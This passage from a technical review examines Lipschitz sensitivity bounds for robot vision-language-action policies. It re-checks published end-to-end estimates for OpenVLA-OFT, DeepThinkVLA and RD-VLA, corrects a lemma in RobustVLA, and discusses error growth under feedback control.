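rounded down, where L is the noise-to-action constant and Φ⁻¹ the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For two modes with 40% each, it requires only L ≥ 0.31Δ, so it is looser than the direct calculation. At τ = 0.01, the factor in front of L/Δ is about 545, and the limit rarely rules anything out.

Their experiments on four simulated navigation tasks are consistent with the trade-off but are a weaker test of the formula. The sensitivity column gives the measured noise-to-action sensitivity divided by the distance between modes.

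| Task | Modes | Sensitivity / Δ | Share of interpolated noise giving invalid paths | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The two tasks with low sensitivity have many invalid paths and low success. They also have the most modes, so four runs are not enough to separate the effect of smoothness from that of difficulty.

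For the benchmarks that robot researchers use most, the drawback is probably small. Datres and colleagues estimate an average of 1.01 to 1.03 modes per observation for LIBERO and at most 1.23 for the other standard simulated datasets. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after replacing each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which lowered success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. Averaging should have lowered success much more if the modes had been far apart.

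In a task where a real surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, a regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. One generative policy had collapsed to a single mode but still succeeded in 85% of trials, so a policy can do well without covering every mode as long as it avoids the actions between them.

### Units, rotations and blocks of actions

Policies usually work with normalised values, computed by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A Lipschitz constant measured on these values must be converted to physical units before it can be compared with a physical tolerance. For example, if the normalised constant is 2 and the commanded position has a standard deviation of 3 cm, a normalised observation change of 0.1 moves the command by at most 2 × 0.1 × 3 cm = 6 mm.

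Displacement and rotation need a common unit, such as the distance the tool tip moves. A point at distance ℓ from the wrist moves by at most ℓθ when the wrist turns by an angle θ in radians. If a perturbation changes the commanded position by 1 cm and the orientation by 0.1 radians, the tip of a 20 cm tool moves by at most 1 + 2 = 3 cm. In the raw action vector, the same two changes would be 0.01 (in metres) and 0.1 (in radians). The gripper command is best reported separately, because it can be much larger than the other changes. If it runs from −1 to 1, switching from open to closed changes the action by 2, more than RD-VLA's mean change of 1.54 under PGD.

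For orientation, Avant and Morgansen split the conversion into two factors:

L_r ≤ μ L_e.

L_e is the Euclidean constant of the network that outputs the rotation parameters, and L_r is the constant with the output measured as a rotation angle. For any two sets of parameters, μ is the largest possible ratio of the angle between their rotations to the Euclidean distance between the parameters. For a rotation written as its axis times its angle, μ is 1. For unit quaternions, which describe a rotation by four numbers whose squares add up to 1, μ is π/√2, or about 2.2.

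However, a network's four raw outputs rarely have length 1, so the software divides them by their length, and this division has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. The raw outputs (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.014 apart, but after division they represent orientations half a turn (π radians) apart. The ratio of these distances is 222, and it grows without limit as the outputs shrink. Axis-times-angle coordinates avoid this problem if the angle may take any value, because every output is then a valid rotation. Avant and Morgansen chose these coordinates for the network whose sensitivity they bounded.

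Many policies predict a block of H future actions at once. If each action in the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the whole block has a Lipschitz constant of at most √H × L in the Euclidean norm. For 16 actions this bound is 4L, so a policy that predicts blocks can look more sensitive than one that predicts single actions, even if no individual action is more sensitive.

How a change in a block of actions affects the robot depends on whether the actions are displacements or target positions. Suppose each of 16 actions shifts by 1 mm in the same direction, a Euclidean distance of 4 mm for the block. If the actions are displacements, the arm ends up 16 mm from where it would have been, compared with 1 mm if they are target positions. The length of the block also affects the number of modes. In the tissue-grasping data, Datres and colleagues estimate 1.47 modes for 10 actions and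 2.27 for 30, since two strategies that begin alike separate only later.

### Training a policy to be less sensitive

Limiting the constant during training costs accuracy wherever the task requires a sharp response. Suppose two observations are a distance d apart and the correct actions are D apart. A policy with constant L can separate its actions by at most Ld, so for at least one of the observations its error is at least

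(D − Ld)/2.

A peg 1 mm to the left of a hole might call for an action of 0.5, and a peg 1 mm to the right for −0.5. If the policy's Lipschitz constant L is 100 per metre, its two actions can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.4 or more. The limit forces no such error if L is at least D/d for every pair of positions, where D is the difference between the required actions and d is the distance between the positions. One can therefore estimate from the demonstrations how low L can be set without forcing errors, although noise in the recorded actions would make the required constant look too high.

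Capping the weight norms, as Newhouse and colleagues did in their language models, gives a proved bound but limits only the product of the norms and can cost much of the accuracy. Adding a penalty on the Jacobian to the training loss targets the actual sensitivity instead, but only at the observations in the training data, so it proves no bound. It also weakens useful responses. For a linear policy a = wx with a correct slope of 5 and inputs of variance 1, minimising

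(w − 5)² + 0.1 w²

gives w = 5/1.1 = 4.55, so every response is 9% too weak.

Gradient normalisation divides the network's output by the norm of its Jacobian at the current observation, then multiplies it by a chosen limit K. K can vary with the observation, which would address the objection that no single constant suits every situation. In ReLU networks, however, the division creates jumps. Suppose the output is 1 + x for negative x and 1 + 2x for positive x. Dividing by the slopes, 1 and 2, makes the normalised output drop from K to K/2 at x = 0. The normalised slope is K everywhere else, but because of the jump the function no longer has a finite Lipschitz constant.

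A precise policy does not always need to be more sensitive. On Tool-Hang, the flow policies had lower ratios than the regression policies and succeeded more often with each architecture (54–75% against 36–64%, averaged over the last five checkpoints). Pan and colleagues didn't limit the sensitivity of either kind of policy during training, so these results don't show how such a limit would affect success.

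Datres and colleagues warn that regularisers penalising the Lipschitz constant "may bias policies toward mode collapse". The risk depends on which constant the regulariser limits. Weight caps limit how sharply the policy's output can change with the noise as well as with the observation, because both inputs pass through the same network. A penalty on only the Jacobian with respect to the observation would not limit sensitivity to the noise. This penalty could still blur places where the policy has to switch modes as the observation changes, so it would work best on tasks where such switches are rare.

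## Checking a published end-to-end estimate for three models

Trinh and colleagues list an action constant, a reasoning constant and an end-to-end constant for each of their three models. The end-to-end values are 0.56 for OpenVLA-OFT, 1.84 for DeepThinkVLA and 4.61 for RD-VLA. Each is an average amplification ratio under Gaussian image noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2, rather than the product of stage constants it resembles. These ratios can be used to compare the models, but not to divide the sensitivity among the stages.

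### Where each entry comes from

| Entry | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action constant | 855.8 | 0.0010 | 0.0908 | weight norms for OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA, bin width for DeepThinkVLA |
| Reasoning constant | below 1.0 | about 1.0 | 8.22 | assigned for the first two, 4.61/0.56 for RD-VLA |
| Constant per pass | none | none | 1.192 | twelfth root of 8.22 |
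| Mean action change | 0.112 | 0.368 | 0.922 | measured under noise |
| Amplification ratio | 0.56 | 1.84 | 4.61 | mean action change divided by 0.2 |
| End-to-end constant | 0.56 | 1.84 | 4.61 | same as the amplification ratio |

Only the mean action change row comes from running the models under noise. The end-to-end row could not have been calculated by multiplying the stage constants, because the product bound also needs a vision constant, which Trinh and colleagues do not give.

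The paper contrasts OpenVLA-OFT's action bound of 855.8 with its end-to-end figure of 0.56. The bound may well be loose, but this comparison doesn't measure how loose, because the 855.8 is per unit of change in the features that enter the action head and the 0.56 is per unit of noise in the pixels. A fair test would measure how much the noise changes those features.

OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning module, so its reasoning constant should be exactly 1, the value Trinh and colleagues use in their derivation. Their table instead has "< 1.0", with a note that the model's two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, attenuate Gaussian noise. Any such attenuation belongs in a vision constant. It also can't by itself explain why OpenVLA-OFT is less sensitive than RD-VLA, which, according to Tur and colleagues, uses the same two encoders.

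DeepThinkVLA's reasoning constant is based on its success rate, which is a poor measure of sensitivity. The noise moved DeepThinkVLA's actions 3.3 times as far as OpenVLA-OFT's, but DeepThinkVLA's success rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for OpenVLA-OFT.

A model's measured sensitivity to its reasoning text can depend heavily on the test. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports success in 96.8% of episodes with the model's own reasoning text, 96.5% with the text masked and 85.1% with random text in its place. On the goal suite, random text lowered success from 96.8% to 60.2%. A constant inferred from the masking test would imply that the text hardly matters, although the random-text results suggest that it matters a lot.

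### Larger ratios in the same study

A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as every observed ratio. For DeepThinkVLA, the FGSM attack at ε = 2/255 gave an average ratio of 66.6, which is 36 times the supposed end-to-end constant of 1.84. For RD-VLA, PGD at 4/255 gave a ratio of about 96, which is 21 times the supposed constant of 4.61. Comparing separate clean and attacked episodes may inflate these ratios, but the same problem affects the Gaussian figures, which are still far smaller.

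Trinh and colleagues publish no ratio for OpenVLA-OFT under attack, but we can check the estimate indirectly from their success rates. If 0.56 were an upper bound, shifting every pixel value by at most 8/255 would move the action by at most 0.56 × 8/255 = 0.018. In a separate test, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the six arm commands. This noise has a typical length of 0.05 × √6 = 0.12, seven times that limit, yet OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 91.5% of episodes. PGD at 8/255, however, cut its success to 18.2%.

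This is good evidence that PGD moves OpenVLA-OFT's actions by much more than 0.018, but it doesn't strictly disprove the bound, because a consistent error in one direction can do more harm than random noise of the same size. The end-to-end figures also don't predict which model withstands the attack best. OpenVLA-OFT has the lowest figure, but DeepThinkVLA kept a success rate of 49.8% under the same attack.

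### Dividing by the length of the noise

Converting the published per-pixel ratios to Euclidean length requires the image size and the number of cameras. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* and gave the model two images of 224 by 224 pixels, one from a fixed camera and one from a wrist camera. The conversion factor is √150,528, or about 388, if the noise affects one image, and √301,056, or about 549, if it affects both.

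The other two models also appear to use two cameras. RD-VLA turns each of its two images into 256 tokens. OpenVLA-OFT gets the same number from a 224 by 224 image with the same encoders, so RD-VLA's images are probably that size too. Yin and colleagues report that DeepThinkVLA's success rate falls from 97.0% to 86.0% without a wrist camera, which implies that the standard version has one. Trinh and colleagues write the input as a single image and don't specify which cameras received the noise, so the table gives both conversions. Both assume 224 by 224 images for all three models and ignore the clipping of pixel values.

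| Model | Published ratio | Per unit of length, one image disturbed | Per unit of length, both images disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.56 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 1.84 | 0.0047 | 0.0034 |
| RD-VLA | 4.61 | 0.0119 | 0.0084 |

Trinh and colleagues say that OpenVLA-OFT attenuates the noise, because its ratio is below 1, and that the other two models amplify it. After the conversion, all three ratios are far below 1. Pixel values and robot commands have no common unit, so a ratio of 1 doesn't separate attenuation from amplification. The comparison between models doesn't depend on the conversion, as long as all three received the same noise on images of the same size.

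Resizing could distort that comparison. If a model's software shrinks the image after the noise is added, averaging each block of four pixels into one, the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The model would then look half as sensitive as it is. Trinh and colleagues do not state the resolution at which they added the noise.

Even with the units corrected, the ratios are still averages, so they don't bound the worst case. With an action tolerance of 0.14, RD-VLA's converted ratio of 0.0119 would give a "safe" radius of 0.14 / 0.0119 = 11.8. A PGD perturbation of one image at 4/255 has a length of at most 6.1, well inside that radius, but it moved the action by 1.51 on average, almost eleven times the tolerance, and the policy failed every episode.

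The gripper command could also dominate the average. If it switches between −1 and 1, wrong gripper commands in 5.6% of steps would produce OpenVLA-OFT's average change of 0.112, even if the arm commands never changed. A small error in every step could produce the same average.

### Solving for the reasoning constant

RD-VLA's reasoning constant of 8.22 is the ratio 4.61 / 0.56, before rounding. To see what this assumes, write A, R and V for the action, reasoning and vision constants, and suppose that each end-to-end figure equals their product:

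4.61 = A_RD × R_RD × V_RD

0.56 = A_OFT × 1 × V_OFT.

Dividing the first equation by the second and solving for R_RD gives

R_RD = (4.61 / 0.56) × (A_OFT × V_OFT) / (A_RD × V_RD).

The result is 8.2 only if the two models have the same product of vision and action constants. The published action constants are 855.8 and 0.0908. If the vision constants are equal, then

R_RD = (4.61 / 0.56) × (855.8 / 0.0908) ≈ 77,600.

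The value 77,600 is a recalculation from the published entries. Trinh and colleagues do not report it, and it is not suitable as an estimate. It corresponds to a factor of 2.56 per pass, while 8.2 corresponds to a factor of 1.192. Both values come from the same data, and the result depends on whether the calculation uses the action constants in the table.

If we keep 8.22 and let the vision constants differ, solving each row for the missing vision constant gives 0.00065 for OpenVLA-OFT, 1,840 for DeepThinkVLA and 6.2 for RD-VLA, again by our own arithmetic. These values differ by a factor of nearly three million, which is hardly credible for measurements of three vision stages, even though vision constants depend on the scale of the features and can differ between models. Any error in the other entries also changes these values, such as the use of a bin width as DeepThinkVLA's action constant.

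The conflict arises because the calculation treats an inequality as an equation. The product bound only requires the measured ratio to be no larger than A × R × V. Suppose that the two models really do share the same vision-times-action product P. The measurements then require

0.56 ≤ P and 4.61 ≤ P × R_RD.

Both conditions hold with P = 4.61 and R_RD = 1, and also with P = 0.56 and R_RD = 1,000. The first case shows that the loop need not amplify anything. Even with a shared product, the two measurements can't determine the reasoning constant or bound it from above or below.

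There is also little reason to expect the two models to have the same product. Trinh and colleagues point out that both have a Prismatic backbone, but the backbones contain different language models. OpenVLA-OFT uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, while RD-VLA uses a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Since OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning stage, its language model must count as part of the vision or the action stage. The back-solved value for the loop therefore includes any difference in sensitivity between the two language models.

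A better test would be to train a single-pass action head on RD-VLA's own backbone and repeat the noise experiment. Any remaining difference would come from the action modules, including the loop, rather than the backbone. A first step that needs no training is to run the existing model on clean and noisy versions of the same image and record how much its values differ before the loop, after the loop and at the output.

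### A ratio that falls as the perturbation grows

If a policy responded in proportion to the perturbation, its amplification ratio would be the same at every perturbation size. DeepThinkVLA's falls by a factor of eight over the range that Trinh and colleagues tested with FGSM:

| ε | Mean action change | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.522 | 66.6 |
| 4/255 | 0.650 | 41.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.822 | 26.2 |
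| 16/255 | 0.931 | 14.8 |
| 32/255 | 1.030 | 8.2 |

The perturbation grows 16-fold but the action change only doubles, so the ratio falls mostly because its denominator grows. If the action change had grown in proportion to the perturbation, it would have reached 16 × 0.522 ≈ 8.4 at ε = 32/255. That is impossible if all seven action numbers lie between −1 and 1, since two such actions can be at most 2√7 ≈ 5.3 apart.

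The ratio hasn't levelled off at the smallest ε, so 66.6 isn't the model's sensitivity to very small changes either. DeepThinkVLA chooses discrete tokens, so its output can jump, and the ratio could keep rising as ε shrinks.

Comparing separate episodes may also contribute. A straight line through the measurements at the two smallest perturbations gives an action change of 0.39 at ε = 0. Two points can't show whether the responses are linear in this range, but if they are, the robots' drifting apart would account for most of the 0.522 measured at 2/255. DeepThinkVLA's action change under Gaussian noise is similar, at 0.368, so its ratio of 1.84 might largely reflect this drift.

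Trinh and colleagues give ratios for Gaussian noise only at σ = 0.2, although they measured success at several noise levels. The three models may saturate at different rates, so the factor of 8.2 between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT could be quite different at σ = 0.05.

The statistical uncertainty of that factor is also unclear. The ratios are 0.56 ± 0.19 for OpenVLA-OFT and 4.61 ± 1.55 for RD-VLA, and the table doesn't define the ± values. Trinh and colleagues state elsewhere that they report standard errors throughout. If so, and if the errors are independent, the factor of 8.2 has a standard error of about 3.9. If the values are instead standard deviations over 600 episodes per model, the standard error is about 0.2.

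### What the comparison does support

The data are strong evidence that this version of RD-VLA is much more fragile under image noise than the other two models. At σ = 0.2, its success rate fell from 89.2% to 14.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT reached 89.0% and DeepThinkVLA 92.7%. RD-VLA differs statistically significantly from both after correction for multiple tests, but the other two do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.30).

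Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with disturbances such as changed lighting and reworded instructions. Each entry in the table is a success rate over 240 episodes.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% | 92.5% |
| Sensor noise | 78.8% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Lighting | 97.5% | 90.0% | 41.7% |
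| Background textures | 77.5% | 76.2% | 12.1% |
| Camera position | 57.5% | 76.2% | 13.8% |
| Object layout | 46.2% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Reworded instruction | 85.0% | 72.5% | 25.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.5% | 47.5% | 25.4% |

These results don't depend on any Lipschitz estimate, so they are better evidence of fragility than the end-to-end column. They also suggest that RD-VLA's small language model may be brittle in general, since rewording the instruction lowered the policy's success by 67 points without changing the camera images. The loop might also be responsible for the drop, because it receives the language model's features at every pass.

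Measuring action changes is still worthwhile because, across 7,752 pairs of clean and disturbed episodes, larger changes were associated with lower success (correlation −0.67). That correlation pools different models and attacks, so it doesn't mean that a given change harms every model equally. For example, under Gaussian noise, DeepThinkVLA's actions changed more than OpenVLA-OFT's, but its success didn't fall more.

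Trinh and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. They tested only one model per type of reasoning, so they describe every claim about a type as an observation about a single model. They tried to add a second model that reasons in text, but their fine-tuned version failed every trial episode. They leave any Lipschitz claim that isolates the encoder, the reasoning stage and the action head to future work. They describe the calculation behind 1.192 as a one-parameter fit at a single depth, and their own depth test rejected the growth it predicted.

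These caveats conflict with other passages in the study. One attributes the amplification to the recurrent reasoning layers, and a figure caption calls the reasoning stage "the structural multiplier", citing the factor of 8.22. The caveats are more reliable because none of the measurements separates the stages.

### A checklist for reporting an end-to-end figure

- **Kind of number:** State whether the figure is a proved upper bound, the largest observed ratio or an average. Only a proved upper bound gives a safe radius.
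- **Input:** Give the norm, the range of pixel values, the image size and the cameras disturbed. Specify whether the perturbation enters before or after resizing.
- **Output:** Give the units of the action and whether the figure covers one action or a block. Report displacement, rotation and gripper changes separately.
- **Raw values:** Publish the action change and the length of the perturbation as well as their ratio, so that others can convert the figure.
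- **Perturbation size:** Test several sizes and keep halving the smallest until the ratio stops changing. If it never does, report the whole series.
- **Pairing:** Compute the clean and disturbed actions from the same recorded scene, with the same random numbers. If only whole episodes are available, measure how far two episodes diverge under a negligible perturbation.
- **Spread:** Report the largest ratio next to the average, and label every ± value as a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
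- **Stage constants:** For each one, list the layers it covers, the inputs on which it holds and the method used. Leave the entry blank for any stage that nobody measured, and don't fill it by dividing one model's result by another's.
- **Attribution:** Before blaming a stage, replace it while keeping the rest of the model fixed, or measure the change in the values entering and leaving it.
- **Number of models:** State how many models represent each design, and limit the conclusion to those models if there is only one per design.

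## From one action to a whole task: sensitivity under feedback

A policy's Lipschitz constant limits how much a disturbance can change one action. A LIBERO episode has up to 300 actions, and each changes the next camera image. If a disturbance pushes the arm 1 cm to the left, the next image shows that shift, and the policy may steer back or drift further away. Two policies with the same constant can differ in how they respond, so the constant alone doesn't determine whether the task fails.

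### How a state error grows

Let s_t be the physical state at step t, meaning the positions of the robot and the objects. The policy π chooses an action a_t, and the dynamics f produce the next state, s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t). We compare an undisturbed run with one in which a disturbance shifts the perceived state by up to ε at every step. Let d_t be the distance between the two runs' states at step t.

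Two constants are needed. The dynamics constant L_f limits the distance between the next two states to L_f times the sum of the state distance and the action distance. The policy constant λ limits how far the action moves per unit change in the perceived state. The perceived states differ by at most d_t + ε, so the actions differ by at most λ(d_t + ε), and

d_(t+1) ≤ L_f ( d_t + λ(d_t + ε) ) = L_f(1 + λ) d_t + L_f λ ε.

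This has the same form as the recursion for errors that arise inside the stages, with time steps in place of stages. Write q for the per-step factor L_f(1 + λ) and w for the new disturbance L_f λ ε. If both runs start in the same state, then after T steps

d_T ≤ w (1 + q + ... + q^(T−1)) = w (q^T − 1)/(q − 1).

The table gives this bound as a multiple of w.

| Per-step factor q | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
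|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 | about 45 million |

After ten steps the three cases are hard to tell apart, but after 100 steps the error bound is 131 times as large for a factor of 1.05 as for a factor of 0.95.

For pixel noise, the term λε becomes the image-to-action constant times the norm of the noise. An end-to-end estimate for image noise therefore describes w. The factor q depends on how the policy responds when the robot or an object is in a different place, which a test with image noise doesn't measure.

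### Feedback that corrects its own errors

The recursion is valid, but it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an arm moves along a line, x is its distance from the target, and each action is a displacement, so the next position is x + a. The policy removes 5% of the error at each step:

a = −0.05x.

Here L_f is 1 and λ is 0.05, so multiplying out the separate constants gives q = 1.05. The actual next position is x − 0.05x = 0.95x. If something pushes the arm by 1 mm in the same direction at every step, the bound after 100 steps is 2.6 m, but the arm is only 20 mm off.

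The policy a = +0.05x has the same two constants but steers away from the target, so the pushes do add up to 2.6 m. The separate constants measure how strongly a policy reacts but not in which direction, so a bound computed from them must cover both policies.

In manipulation, if distance is measured by the positions of objects that stay where they are put, the factor L_f(1 + λ) obtained from the separate constants is at least 1 for every policy. If a cup stands 1 cm further left in one run than in another and the robot does nothing in either, the difference is still 1 cm a step later, so L_f is at least 1.

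The remedy is to treat robot and policy as one function, s → f(s, π(s)). Its Jacobian is

J_s + J_a J_π,

where J_s and J_a describe how the next state depends on the current state and on the action, and J_π how the action depends on the state. For the arm this is 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.95. The signs survive because the addition comes before the norm, as when two paths through a policy partly cancel.

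Reducing a policy's sensitivity can make the robot worse at its task. The table compares different values of k, the strength of the correction a = −kx. Each push is 1 mm. The last column gives the typical position error after 100 steps with no pushes, if the sensor adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm.

| k | Factor from separate constants | Actual factor | Error after 100 pushes | Error from sensor noise |
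|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 mm | 0 mm |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 20 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 mm | 5.8 mm |
| 2.1 | 3.10 | −1.10 | 6.6 m | about 630 m |

A policy with k = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero and never corrects anything. A larger k corrects pushes better but passes on more sensor noise, and beyond k = 2 the arm overshoots by more each time. The best k depends on whether the pushes or the sensor noise is larger.

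### The bound in RobustVLA

A recent analysis of VLAs leaves out part of the recursion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises the task and receives rewards, and add a penalty on its sensitivity. To justify the penalty, they bound how much reward the model loses relative to an expert over H steps. The bound is of the order

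H L_r L_f^H (ε_offline + λ ε_s),

where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, ε_s the size of the observation error, and ε_offline the largest difference between the model's and the expert's actions in the same state.

The mistake is in the first lemma of the proof. At step t the model is in state s_t and the expert, in its own run, is in a different state s\*_t. The proof nevertheless compares the model's action with the action the expert would take in s_t. This drops the policy's reaction to the distance that has already built up between the two states. With the missing term λd_t restored, the recursion is

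d_(t+1) ≤ L_f(1 + λ) d_t + L_f(λ ε_s + ε_offline),

whereas the published factor in front of d_t is only L_f. The proofs for action noise and for combined disturbances repeat the step.

A one-dimensional example shows that the published lemma can fail. Let the next state be 0.5(s + a), and let model and expert both use a = 2s, so that L_f is 0.5, λ is 2 and ε_offline is 0. Both start at s = 0, and the model's observation is always too high by ε. The model's next state is then 1.5s + ε, so after ten steps it is about 113ε from the expert, which stays at 0. The lemma bounds this distance by 2ε. A corollary in the paper rules out exponential growth whenever L_f is below 1, but the proof requires L_f(1 + λ) to be below 1.

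The correction makes λ more important, because λ now affects the growth rate as well as the size of each new disturbance. With L_f = 1, no offline error and 100 steps, lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.04 reduces the published bound on the state error from 5ε_s to 4ε_s, and the corrected bound from about 130ε_s to about 50ε_s. However, the corrected bound still uses separate constants, so, like the published one, it is smallest for a policy that never reacts.

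In practice, the penalty acts on the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues compute this gradient with respect to embeddings inside the language model, because computing it with respect to the pixels would take too much memory. The penalty therefore doesn't directly limit the vision encoder's sensitivity. A second penalty keeps the average action from changing abruptly between training updates. The table compares the method's success rates on LIBERO with those of the starting model and of RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement learning method without these penalties. The curriculum version adjusts the training noise according to the model's success rate.

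| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five image disturbances | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Average of three levels of action noise | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Image rotation and action noise together | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gains over RIPT-VLA are small. In the combined test, with 50 episodes for each of 40 tasks, the version without a curriculum differs by 0.5 points, which is well within sampling error. RobustVLA also trained with ten additional reward terms, while RIPT-VLA used only success or failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. An ablation on the goal suite provides better evidence, since removing either penalty lowered success under the combined disturbance. The penalty probably helps a little, but these success rates don't measure how far it reduced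 λ.

### Corrections that the demonstrations do not contain

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, which include few examples of recovering from mistakes if the expert rarely makes them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this lack of recovery examples can make errors grow exponentially, even in systems that seem harmless.

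They assume that the learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and doesn't know the dynamics, and that the expert is smooth and deterministic. They also assume that the system is stable both under the expert's control and with no control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least as fast as Cρ^t after t steps, with C ≥ 1 and ρ below 1.

For some families of such tasks, a learner with n demonstrations can match the expert's actions in the states the expert visits, up to an error of order ε_n. But for any learning method that returns smooth policies, there is a task in the family on which the error in operation over H steps is at least a constant times

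min( 1.05^H ε_n, 1/(M L²) ).

L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's average action, and M limits how quickly the slope of that average action changes. The result covers policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 131. Limiting L doesn't avoid the problem, since a smaller L raises the cap on this lower bound.

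The core of the proof is a pair of two-dimensional systems that look identical in the demonstrations. To imitate the expert, the learner must respond to the second coordinate in a way that cancels its influence on the first. With that response in place, and for one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the learner's response to that error. The two multipliers differ by 2.375, so for any a at least one has a magnitude of at least 1.1875. At 1.1875 per step, an error grows by a factor of about 29 million in 100 steps. The expert's response would reduce the error to zero in either system, but no demonstration contains such an error, so the learner has no data to determine which response is correct.

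Simchowitz and colleagues also prove when this growth doesn't occur. If the learned policy itself keeps the system stable, the error in operation is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total error on the expert's states, however long the task. The policy's Lipschitz constant then enters as a multiplier and not as the base of a power. If the demonstrations cover the surrounding states well enough, simple imitation of a stabilising expert gives a bound that grows only in proportion to H. If the dynamics can be unstable without control, however, there are tasks on which the error grows as 2^H, up to a cap, for every learning method and every kind of policy.

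In simulations of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error in operation rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Policies that executed blocks of four or eight actions without a new observation avoided exponential error growth. They attribute this to the system's own stability, which damps errors while a block runs. Many VLAs also predict blocks of actions, so this could help them too, but only where the robot and the objects settle by themselves. The theorem proves that bad cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are in manipulation.

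### A guarantee for control from camera images

A guarantee for a whole run is possible if the dynamics are known. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) assumes linear dynamics and a learned perception map that estimates part of the state, such as a vehicle's position, from each image. A linear controller acts on these estimates.

They need four numbers:

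- R_0 is the largest perception error on the training images.
- S limits how fast the perception error can grow with distance from a training state, up to a radius r.
- G is the closed-loop gain from perception errors to the state. It includes the controller's corrections.
- D is the largest distance from the training states that the system would reach with perfect perception.

Write d for the largest distance from the training states during the run and e for the largest perception error. Then e ≤ R_0 + S d, because perception gets worse away from the training data, and d ≤ D + G e, because perception errors drive the system away from it. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

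d ≤ (D + G R_0) / (1 − S G),

provided that S G is below 1 and the right-hand side is at most r. This is Zames's condition that the gain once around a loop must be below one.

For example, let R_0 = 0.02 m, S = 0.3, D = 0.1 m and r = 0.5 m. With G = 2, the system stays within 0.35 m of the training states, and the perception error stays below 0.125 m. With G = 3, the formula gives 1.6 m, which lies outside the radius where S is valid, so there is no guarantee. (The paper's printed bound on e has D where the derivation gives S D, which makes it too small when S is above 1.)

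S measures the slope of the error, not of the perception map, so a map that reports every position correctly has S = 0 even though it responds fully to movement. Useful sensitivity therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, as it would a bound based on λ. Dean and colleagues also prove that their condition can't be relaxed in general, because for some systems an error function with slope S makes the loop unstable as soon as G reaches 1/S.

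They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data over 200 runs, while standard controllers designed without it drifted away until perception failed.

The assumptions are hard to meet for a VLA. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) presents the method for linear systems, but grasping an object changes the dynamics abruptly. A VLA also has no separate position estimate whose error one could measure. Finally, estimating S requires a dense grid of images around every training state, plus an assumed Lipschitz constant for the error between grid points. With ten grid values per dimension, each training state needs 10,000 images if the state has four dimensions and ten million if it has seven.

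### Action changes and task success

Without such a guarantee, one can only observe how changes in actions relate to success. Gaussian image noise changes DeepThinkVLA's actions more than OpenVLA-OFT's but lowers its success rate less (by 0.3 points against 7.5). The exact size of OpenVLA-OFT's drop is not very informative, because in the tests by Trinh and colleagues its success rate varied irregularly with the noise level, from 90.2% at σ = 0.05 to 96.0% at 0.1 and 89.0% at 0.2.

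Comparing cases where the action changes by similar amounts is more informative. For action noise, the table gives the typical length of the noise added to the six arm commands.

| Model and disturbance | Action change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, image noise σ = 0.2 | 0.11 | 89.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, action noise σ = 0.05 | 0.12 | 91.5% |
| DeepThinkVLA, action noise σ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 86.7% |
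| DeepThinkVLA, image noise σ = 0.2 | 0.37 | 92.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA, FGSM at 16/255 | 0.93 | 41.5% |
| RD-VLA, image noise σ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 14.8% |

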